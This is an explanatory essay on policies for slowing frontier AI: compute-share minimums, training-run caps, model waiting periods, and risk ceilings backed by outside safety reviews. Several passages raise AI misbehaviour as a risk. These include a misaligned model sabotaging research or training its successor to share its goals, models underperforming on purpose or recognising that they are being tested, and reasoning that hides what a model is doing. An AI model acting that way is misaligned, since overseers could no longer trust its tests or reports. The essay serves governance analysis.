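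### From 50/50 to 70/25/5

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for customers and 50 for research, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025. For simplicity, assume all 50 research units go to capabilities, although OpenAI and Anthropic both do some safety research. If the government then requires at least 70% for external inference and at least 25% for published safety research, at most 5 units are left for capabilities. Those 5 units must cover training, experiments and running any AI systems that do research.

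The AI Futures Project also assumes that safety researchers will make discoveries along the way that advance capabilities as much as another 5 units of computing power would. The company therefore has the equivalent of 10 units for capabilities.

| Use of compute | OpenAI's 2025 split | Anthropic's 2025 split | Under both minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| External inference | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Published safety research | 0 | 0 | 25 |
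| Capabilities research | 50 | 60 | 5 |
| Leakage from safety research | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Effective capabilities research | 50 | 60 | 10 |

Compute for capabilities falls by 90% from OpenAI's starting point and by 92% from Anthropic's. After counting the leakage, the reductions are 80% and 83%, respectively.

The leakage figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If half of the safety compute ended up advancing capabilities, the company would have the equivalent of 17.5 units for capabilities, a 65% cut from 50. If the publication rule failed completely and all 25 units went to capabilities, the cut would be only 40%. This is a good reason to start with a small safety share and monitor the research it produces.

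### Why progress would fall by less than compute

A company that loses most of its research compute will drop its least promising experiments first, so the remaining units will do more than their proportional share of the work. Its researchers will also still be there, and they can spend more time choosing and designing each experiment. As a purely illustrative case, suppose the rate of progress varies with the square root of research compute while everything else stays the same:

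new rate ÷ old rate = √(new compute ÷ old compute)

A cut from 50 units to 5 would then leave progress at about 32% of its former rate, or 45% if the leaked units are included. Nobody has shown that the square root is the right relationship, but under any formula with diminishing returns, progress falls less than compute does.

Epoch AI's figures for 2024 give a more concrete reason. If final training runs take about a tenth of research compute, they need 5 of the original 50 units, which is the amount the 70/25/5 split leaves. A company could still train a new flagship model on its old schedule if it gave up nearly all its other experiments. It would soon run short of new ideas for the model, though it could draw on published research and its own unused findings.

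A compute cut would slow research more once AI systems do the research. A company that loses compute today keeps its human staff, but an automated company would have to run both its AI researchers and their experiments on the same 5 units, so a cut would reduce both. The AI Futures Project models its minimums as starting at the Automated Coder milestone, when software engineering would already depend on compute in this way.

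### Time gained too early

The AI Futures Project's own main objection to a constant share is that most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. For example, suppose that at full speed the first stage after Automated Coder would take 12 months and the next, more dangerous stage only 3, because better AI systems would be doing the research. A compute rule that made both stages take three times as long would add 24 months to the first stage but only 6 to the second.

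The group would prefer the reverse. It thinks that moving too fast is riskier in the later stage, and that extra time is more useful then because AI systems will be good enough to help with alignment research and governance. It makes a partial exception if companies can't protect their models from theft or distillation, because spending longer at lower levels of capability would then leave competitors with less to steal or copy.

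Growth in total compute adds to the problem, because 5% of a growing fleet is a growing number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If a company's fleet kept growing at that rate, its 5% share would reach the original 50 units after about 20 months. The company would also have to find customers for 14 times as much inference compute as it used for capabilities, which might slow the expansion.

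Officials could raise the minimums as models improve, and the AI Futures Project recommends using capability measurements such as the ECI to help adjust them. Different measures can give conflicting results, so this would bring back the same problem that makes triggers hard to set. The group's longer list of options also includes absolute limits, which would keep a company's research compute from growing with its fleet.

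### Ways around a minimum share

External inference can produce material for training better models. A developer could arrange for an outside company to buy access to its model, use it to generate synthetic data, filter the results and send them back. The outside company could also run the practice attempts that reinforcement learning depends on, grade them and return them. Both would count as serving a customer. The developer could also save its model's conversations with ordinary users and train on those.

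The AI Futures Project would close these routes by having companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from external inference. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check compliance. The ban on customer data would also hurt ordinary users, since companies could no longer use records of their models' mistakes to train better ones.

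A rule would also have to specify whose compute counts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI considers it debatable whether this capacity belongs in the developer's total. Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models may add up to 25% to OpenAI's own fleet. Suppose our company has 100 units of its own and a partner runs its models on another 25. If the rule counts both, the 70% requirement comes to 87.5 units. The partner supplies 25, so the company must supply 62.5 and keeps 37.5 for other uses. If the partner's units don't count, the company must supply 70 and keeps 30.

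Google and Meta use enormous numbers of AI chips for work other than frontier AI, such as advertising, and Epoch AI could not cleanly separate the two. If a loosely written rule let Google count the chips it uses to recommend advertisements as external inference, Google might meet a 70% minimum without moving any chips away from research.

More efficient methods weaken any limit on compute, even if every company obeys it. If researchers find a way to get the same result from an experiment with half the operations, a company can do with 5 units of compute what used to take 10. Running costs are also falling. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of running one broad set of benchmarks at a given score has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year. The estimate is very uncertain. A different way of averaging gives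 a factor of 32,000, or 27 if one outlying group of results is left out. But even at the lowest of these rates, a company with a fixed budget for running AI researchers could soon afford far more of them at today's level of ability. Researchers use compute to find such savings, so a compute limit would slow the search but not stop it.

### Caps on a single training run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares works, has proposed limiting the size of each training run as part of a wider international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how the rules would apply to a new model:

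| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No declaration needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer declares the run and gets approval; inspectors monitor it and can pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to post-training, the further training a model gets after pretraining. People could keep using models of any size from before the agreement and could post-train them up to that limit. MIRI would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

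MIRI calculates that sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed, they would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² in about a week, so a determined small group could cross it, but hobbyists are unlikely to do so by accident. If OpenAI could have used its entire end-of-2025 fleet for one run at the same speed per chip, it would have reached 10²⁴ operations in about ten minutes.

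MIRI deliberately set its limit on training runs, 10²⁴ operations, below the level of existing frontier models. A run of that size costs around a million dollars, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 times MIRI's limit. At the speed used in MIRI's calculation, 5% of OpenAI's fleet could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about 67 days. The 70/25/5 division would therefore still let a large company train frontier models, which MIRI's limit would forbid.

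MIRI would ideally limit capabilities directly, but developers can only measure what a model can do after training it, and by then a dangerous model would already exist. Developers can estimate the number of training operations in advance, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips. More operations also tend to produce a more capable model, at least when the training methods and data stay the same.

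Nobody knows how many operations it would take to build a superintelligent system, or even an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws predict only a model's loss, and someone would still have to work out what that loss means for real-world abilities. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both are improving quickly. MIRI calls its limit of 10²⁴ operations a gamble that this is too little computation to build superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard.

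Someone who thinks dangerous AI is still far off will find a limit this low unreasonable, because it would rule out many new models that pose no danger. A low limit is also harder to enforce. MIRI acknowledges that a training run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000.

Better algorithms would make a fixed cap weaker every year. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and says newer data suggest a faster rate. At the threefold rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match, in two years, one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. MIRI would therefore also restrict research on algorithms and let monitored runs use only methods that existed before the agreement. Without these limits on algorithms, officials would have to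 keep lowering the cap, which would then cover more and more ordinary computing.

### Using inference to get around a training cap

Reasoning models get much of their advantage from inference scaling, which means using more compute on each answer after training. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that this could undermine rules based on training compute, because companies could use inference scaling to get more out of finished models or, inside the training process, to produce better ones.

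Ruiloba Portilla measured how well extra inference makes up for less training by comparing models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 70%, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the extra inference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, although these token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both figures fall within the range of 10 to 100 times that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier.

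By using more computing power on each answer, a developer who stayed under MIRI's limit could sometimes match a model trained with ten times as much. That would be expensive in a product with a billion users, but it might be acceptable to a company that wanted answers to a few hard research questions.

There seems to be a limit to how much extra inference can make up for less training. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising once a model had used enough tokens, and models with more training scored higher with the same number of tokens. The benefit of extra tokens also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models, one trained with about nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained 5.15 times as much per additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a different test. If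 inference helps small models least on difficult work, a training cap would remain more effective for tasks like AI research. However, the data come mostly from science and other subjects with checkable answers, and they don't cover generating many answers and keeping only the best.

Ruiloba Portilla finds Ord's other concern harder to dismiss. A developer could let a model work on many problems for a long time, keep its best solutions and train a new model of the same size to produce them quickly. Given more time, the new model could then produce even better training data. Repeating these steps is a form of recursive self-improvement in which no single run has to be very large. It isn't clear from public data whether companies already do this, but it is becoming more practical because inference is getting much cheaper and developers are choosing smaller models that cost less to run. Model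 size, relative to what a standard scaling rule would recommend for the training compute, has been falling by about half every 15 months.

This makes it awkward to combine a minimum share for inference with a training cap. The minimum would move compute into inference, which can weaken the cap, so the ban on training with AI-generated data from outside would become much more important. The cap would also need a rule for counting a training run's operations, and MIRI acknowledges that researchers have not settled exactly how to count them. If the rule left out the inference used to generate training data, a developer could use 10²⁶ operations to generate the data and still declare a run of just under 10²⁴.

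## Waiting periods before new models can do AI research

In recursive self-improvement, each new model helps build the next, so every generation may arrive sooner than the last. A waiting period slows this loop by barring a company from using a new model for AI research for a fixed time after its training ends. The company can still divide its compute however it likes, but its researchers have to work with older models in the meantime.

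### Nine months, 90 days and 14 days

About a week after the July statement, the AI Futures Project suggested that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It also considered a fixed ceiling on how capable the models used for research could be. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) call an age rule a lag and a fixed ceiling a freeze. Researchers get better models over time under a lag, while a freeze keeps them on the same ones until officials raise the ceiling.

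In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much shorter wait as part of an outline for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. During the wait, companies could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models.

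In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says he wants to draw a line somewhere between jobs that AI models have done for years, such as writing code to filter data, and future models building their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow the latter. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), he calls the waiting period "a control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

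Anthropic has pledged to wait 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research. Safety and security staff can use it immediately, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. As worded, the pledge covers only capabilities research, so Anthropic could also use the model on its products from the first day.

Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and "a first small step". He also said Anthropic may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Reuters, which wrote the article, interpreted the gap between 14 days and his own recommendation as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors.

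Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. This is a one-time delay, whereas the 14-day wait would recur with every model that advances the frontier.

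### A three-month cycle

Suppose each generation takes three months, or about 91 days, to build with its predecessor's help, and that no work on it can begin until the predecessor's waiting period ends. Then

new cycle ÷ old cycle = 1 + (wait ÷ building time)

| Wait | Time from one model to the next | Compared with no wait | Models in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 days | 1 | 8 |
| 14 days | 105 days | 1.15 times | about 7 |
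| 60 days | 151 days | 1.66 times | about 5 |
| 90 days | 181 days | about 2 times | 4 |
| Nine months | 12 months | 4 times | 2 |

Anthropic's wait makes the cycle about 15% longer, while a 90-day wait doubles it and a nine-month wait makes it four times as long.

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which may be only slightly worse. During the wait, the company can also prepare data, set up chips and even start pretraining the new model's successor. Once a run has started, it takes about as long whichever model wrote its code.

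The cost of working with the previous model depends on how much faster research would go with the new one. If the new model would make research s times as fast, and the wait ends before the next model is finished, the wait adds

extra days = wait × (1 − 1/s)

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, counting AI systems' work as labour. If a new model doubled research labour and compute stayed the same, progress would be 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. A 14-day wait would then lengthen the three-month cycle by about 4 days (5% instead of 15%), and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by about 29 days (31% instead of 100%). A nine-month rule would slow progress more than this formula implies, because researchers might have to use a model several generations old.

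More detailed simulations also give modest delays. Lifland assumed that a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. In the median result, the wait delayed full automation of AI research by about two months and AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout this period, the same milestones would come about two and four weeks later, respectively. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

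In both analyses, the delay builds up over several generations, so the total can exceed a single wait. The analyses roughly agree, but both rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that extra time.

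A waiting period also doesn't slow progress that comes from more compute. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra research compute that Anthropic would have bought to keep up with its faster researchers. If that is right, limiting research compute may slow progress more than keeping new models out of research. elifland and romeo rate compute caps as similarly good or slightly better than waiting periods, and would ideally use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

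### The argument over 14 days

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's pledge almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of its Claude models before it loses the ability to stop its AI from taking control. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the company would gain only 84 days. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate, and his assumption that progress stops is also generous. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days, which allows for continued work with older models, is less than half of his.

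Häggström's deeper objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that, and he wants Anthropic to stop altogether. Amodei rejects stopping, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A longer wait would not settle this disagreement, since Häggström objects to building these systems at all while they might kill everyone.

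Lifland, who also wants a pause, views the pledge more favorably. He calls 14 days "non-negligible" and thinks the experiment is useful practice. Anthropic will have to decide which models the wait covers and which projects count as capabilities research, and a regulator imposing a longer wait would face the same questions. The results would be more useful to others if Anthropic published the difficult cases.

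Lifland is less impressed by the postponed pretraining run. In his simulation, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects that estimate is slightly too low. The delay is probably so short partly because research continues in the meantime, so the run can start with better methods in January than in November. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". He was thinking of the competition among leading US companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks could erase much of any lead Anthropic had and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

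### More effect when progress is fast

The AI Futures Project likes the nine-month rule partly because it would matter most if AI began improving itself quickly. In the simple example, a 14-day wait adds 15% to a three-month cycle. If better AI cut building time to 30 days, the same wait would add 47%. If building time fell to a week, the wait would triple the length of the cycle. If every model needed its predecessor's help, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, no matter how fast the AI worked.

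Researchers can keep using older models during the waiting period, which weakens the limit. The rule still holds them back more when progress is fast, because a model from three months ago is then much worse than the newest one. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that people who doubt rapid self-improvement may accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow research very little.

The group expects a nine-month rule to allow faster progress than fixed compute shares would while AI is relatively weak, and slower progress once it is stronger. This partly addresses the group's complaint that most of the time added by compute shares comes too early. But the group thinks the nine-month rule has a milder version of the same problem, and that well-run safety requirements would do better.

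The rule could also make it harder for a misaligned model to interfere with its successor. An AI system that does much of a company's research might sabotage experiments or train the next model to share its goals. If companies use only older models for research, weaker systems will do that work for longer, and staff will have more time to find problems in newer models.

### Releasing models to the public first

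Under a nine-month rule, companies would probably release most models to the public before using them for AI research. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and thinks it would help society respond, because outsiders would see what a model can do before it starts speeding up research. Releasing models publicly first would be a large change from current practice. Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that US and EU rules in 2025 focused on systems released to outside users, and that the rules' unclear scope could let internal systems escape oversight.

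A 14-day wait is too short to have this effect reliably. Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the systems that detect attempts at misuse. During that pause, the company's own researchers could still start using a new model for capabilities work after two weeks.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests starting the waiting period only when a company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument. Public release carries risks, since users may get around a model's safeguards, but Patel thinks using the model for self-improvement is much riskier. He concludes that a company that can't make its model safe enough for the public shouldn't use it to build the next one.

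This would prevent companies from improving models that outsiders never see. But it would also give them a reason to release a model before its safeguards are ready. For example, a company might release a model that is unusually good at hacking, despite the damage it could do in public, because every week of delay would also hold up the company's research. Patel's amendment would therefore work better if models also had to pass safety tests before release.

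### What counts as AI research

Auditors would have to look at what a new model is doing and decide whether it is helping with AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with some trial and error. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) defines capabilities work broadly, as anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define it precisely and that there are many edge cases.

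For instance, Dean and Larsen count filtering training data as capabilities work, but Amodei lists writing code to do this among the mundane uses of AI. Under a broad definition, a new model couldn't do even such routine jobs until its waiting period ended. That may be acceptable, because an older model can do them. A narrower definition would spare companies this inconvenience but would let them describe more and more of their research as routine engineering.

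Suppose a new model fixes a bug in software that a company uses both to serve customers and to train models. The fix is ordinary maintenance, but it also makes training faster. An auditor who banned all such work would effectively keep the model out of most of the company's engineering, but allowing it would let the model speed up research indirectly.

Dean and Larsen want companies to log how they use their compute. For each internal use of a model, the log would identify the model and any research jobs it launched. Auditors could then check whether the model was old enough for the work it did. However, a company could still run a new model on chips missing from the log. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a delay to internal use, which does not limit compute, depends on verified compute records.

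If Anthropic released a model on its first day, a rival could use it for AI research right away, because Anthropic's pledge binds only Anthropic. A law could prevent this by applying the same wait to everyone who builds frontier models, whichever company's AI they use.

### When training ends

Developers often keep training a model after they start using it, and they save many versions, called checkpoints, along the way. If the waiting period started with the first checkpoint, a company could save an early version, keep training for three months and use the much better model immediately. If any later change restarted the waiting period, even a small correction would require a new wait.

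annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would give each checkpoint its own clock. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In the meantime, the developer could keep training the model and file new checkpoints.

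This makes the start date easy to check, but it also turns the wait into a rolling delay. A company that filed a checkpoint every day under a 90-day rule would soon have a new one available every day. Its researchers would always be three months behind the newest version, but they would not have to wait three months between improvements.

A rule that covers only significantly better models has a different weakness, because a company could make many small improvements and argue that none of them was significant. annawang would compare each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements count together. The comparison would still depend on capability tests, and a company could gain by making a new model look weaker than it is.

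### Exempting safety work

A strict rule would keep the best available AI away from work that reduces risk. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems during its pretraining delay, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's models found many of them. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. It also suggests limiting safety research to the compute that companies set aside for published work.

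Even an exemption used in good faith weakens one of the rule's main benefits. A new model that helps with alignment research or monitors other AI systems is in a good position to influence its successor. If the model is misaligned, this may be among the worst work to give it in its first weeks. Finding ordinary security flaws seems less dangerous, although it can also require access to sensitive systems.

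annawang's version exempts only safety testing, in which staff study the new model instead of relying on its help. In an emergency, an auditor could also approve one named checkpoint for responding to a specific incident, such as damage that another AI model is already causing. The responsible public body would then confirm or revoke the approval.

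## Safety requirements that must be met before development continues

Under safety requirements, which Leicht calls safety gates, a company may take its next step, such as a larger training run, only after showing that the step is acceptably safe. A waiting period, by contrast, delays safe and dangerous models for the same length of time and then allows both.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) treats the ability to estimate risk and the ability to restrain development as separate requirements for building advanced AI safely. A safety gate needs both, because someone has to judge the danger correctly and the company has to stop if the danger is too great.

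### The 2023 plan for coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out an early version in September 2023 at the Centre for the Governance of AI. AI companies had begun to let outsiders test models before release. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and two versions of Claude and concluded that they lacked the dangerous capabilities it was looking for. But it was unclear what developers should do if a test did find such capabilities. The scheme has five steps:

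1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. The developer or an auditor notifies other developers, who also pause work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
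5. Developers resume work once they reach certain safety thresholds.

The pause would also cover releases and the publication of related research, and developers would restrict access to similar models already in use. A developer can't restrict access to a model once it has published the weights, so Alaga and Schuett advise participants not to publish the weights of frontier models.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or hire a single auditor to test everyone's models. A government could also make the tests and pauses compulsory. Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust law a major obstacle because it may prohibit agreements between competitors to hold back products. They think it might help if an auditor, rather than a competitor, notified the other companies.

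Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But they did not define "sufficiently dangerous". They wanted a threshold high enough to make pauses rare, yet low enough to catch every dangerous model, and left that balance to later research. They also did not specify which models count as similar to a dangerous one, so if one company's model turned out to be good at hacking, its competitors would have to work out which of their own projects to stop.

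### From failed tests to safety cases

Under coordinated pausing, development continues unless a test finds a problem, so a model that deliberately underperforms would pass. Later proposals put more of the burden on the company, which would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system or activity is acceptably safe. The company would have to explain why its tests would have caught a model hiding its abilities, and what would limit the damage if they hadn't.

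Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* applies a similar idea to automated research. It recommends that a responsible third party sign off on any decision to improve AI capabilities rapidly, along with limits on the speed of development.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes mandatory tests by qualified third parties for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model's deployment if it judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei compares this to the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. He adds that stricter rules may become necessary if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

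Anthropic already publishes something close to a safety case. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. The company argues, for example, that its models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment existed. Each claim compensates for possible mistakes in the others. But Anthropic both wrote the argument and decided how much risk was acceptable.

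### A ceiling on each company's risk

The AI Futures Project would take both decisions away from the company. Its best guess at an ideal system is a legal limit on the existential risk (the risk that humans go extinct or permanently lose control to AI) that each company creates.

The government would appoint several outside assessors with the same access as employees. Each would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a future period, such as the next month. The government would average these estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and the average would have to stay below the ceiling. The estimates must look ahead because an investigation after an irreversible disaster would be too late. They would cover training and internal use as well as release.

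Suppose a company catches a model trying to train its successor to share its goals. A compute limit would only slow the company down, but a risk ceiling would probably require it to withdraw the model until it had a good fix. The company could also lower its risk by choosing safer but less efficient algorithms, paying for better monitoring, or giving a named employee the authority to shut off internal models. If its safety case was strong, it could continue at full speed.

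A risk ceiling could avoid the main drawback of compute shares, which add most of their delay too early. A company could move quickly through the safer stages and slow down as the danger grew.

The result would depend heavily on who the assessors were. For example, if three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.3%, 0.5% and 2.5%, the average is 1.1% and the company fails a 1% ceiling. If the third assessor lowers the estimate to 2.1%, the average falls to 0.97% and the company passes, although the other two estimates are still well below the limit. Experts disagree far more widely than this about AI risk, so the choice of assessors could largely decide the result before anyone inspected a company.

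The assessors would also need to agree on what they were estimating. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps. If the definition of a takeover requires a billion deaths, governments may lose the power to intervene long before it is met. An earlier marker, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's data center, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

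### What 1% a month adds up to

The AI Futures Project gives a numerical example, though it stresses that it is highly uncertain about the numbers. In the example, assessors think that getting from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything would take 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. They think safety requirements could reduce this chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group says, this means an average risk of roughly 1% per month.

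If each company has a separate 1% chance of causing a takeover each month, then

total risk = 1 − 0.99^(companies × months)

With three companies, the total reaches 40% after about 17 months, because 0.99^51 is about 0.60. The total depends heavily on the number of companies and the length of the period.

| Companies | Months | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 16% |
| 3 | 17 | 40% |
| 5 | 17 | 57% |
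| 3 | 36 | 66% |

Seventeen months is slightly shorter than the 18 months the same stage would take at full speed. The 1% figure therefore fits a plan that makes development safer without slowing it. If the safety requirements stretched this stage to three years, each company would have to average about 0.47% a month to keep the total at 40%. A government that wants to limit the total would need to lower the monthly ceiling as the period got longer or more companies reached the frontier.

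The formula also assumes that the companies' risks are independent, but the companies probably use similar methods and could share the same hidden flaw. In the extreme case where all three companies fail in the same month or none does, the total risk over 17 months is only 16%. The risks in different months aren't independent either, because much of the uncertainty is about how difficult alignment is. If it is very difficult, every month is more dangerous than the assessors thought.

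The AI Futures Project calls its threshold "enormously high". The FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14 in a million per hour, or roughly 14,000 times the FAA's limit, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash.

The group accepts such a high figure because it expects the alternative to be worse. By the same formula, a 75% risk over 18 months means about 2.5% per company per month. The group suggests aiming for the lowest risk the United States could achieve alone if China did not regulate adequately. The ceiling would tighten if China adopted similar rules and loosen if China sped up. It therefore depends on how far risk can seemingly be reduced under competition, and the remaining risk may be far more than the public would accept. The group also warns that even 1% might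 be very hard to achieve, since companies would need plans for surprises such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected.

### Whether assessors can estimate the risk

Nobody yet produces the quantitative risk estimates this system needs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It is probably the closest thing to the proposed system so far, but the AI Futures Project notes that METR gave no such estimates.

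Anthropic also rates risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

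A regulator with a 1% ceiling would have to turn these words into numbers. Suppose one assessor gives a "very unlikely" flaw a 1% chance of existing and the safeguards a 30% chance of failing to contain it, for a combined risk of 0.3%. Another might choose 5% and 45%, for a combined risk of about 2.3%. Both readings are reasonable, but the company would pass only under the first. Anthropic's claims also don't refer to a particular month, so the assessors would have to guess how the risk is spread over time.

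METR's reviews show that developers and reviewers can disagree about safety evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which METR thought might have weakened the alignment tests.

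In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

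Their agreement therefore provides little reassurance about future models. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument for safety weakens with every improvement in capability. It would be weakest in the later stages of automated research, when a ceiling would matter most.

The review was also relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The disagreement remained even when reviewers had better access. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already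 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Assessors can also be wrong about safeguards that everyone believes are working. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. An assessor who trusted those classifiers would have underestimated the risk during that time. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other problems, including an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also repeatedly exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training. The AI Futures Project hopes a risk ceiling would discourage that practice, because a model can learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader but no longer shows what the model is doing.

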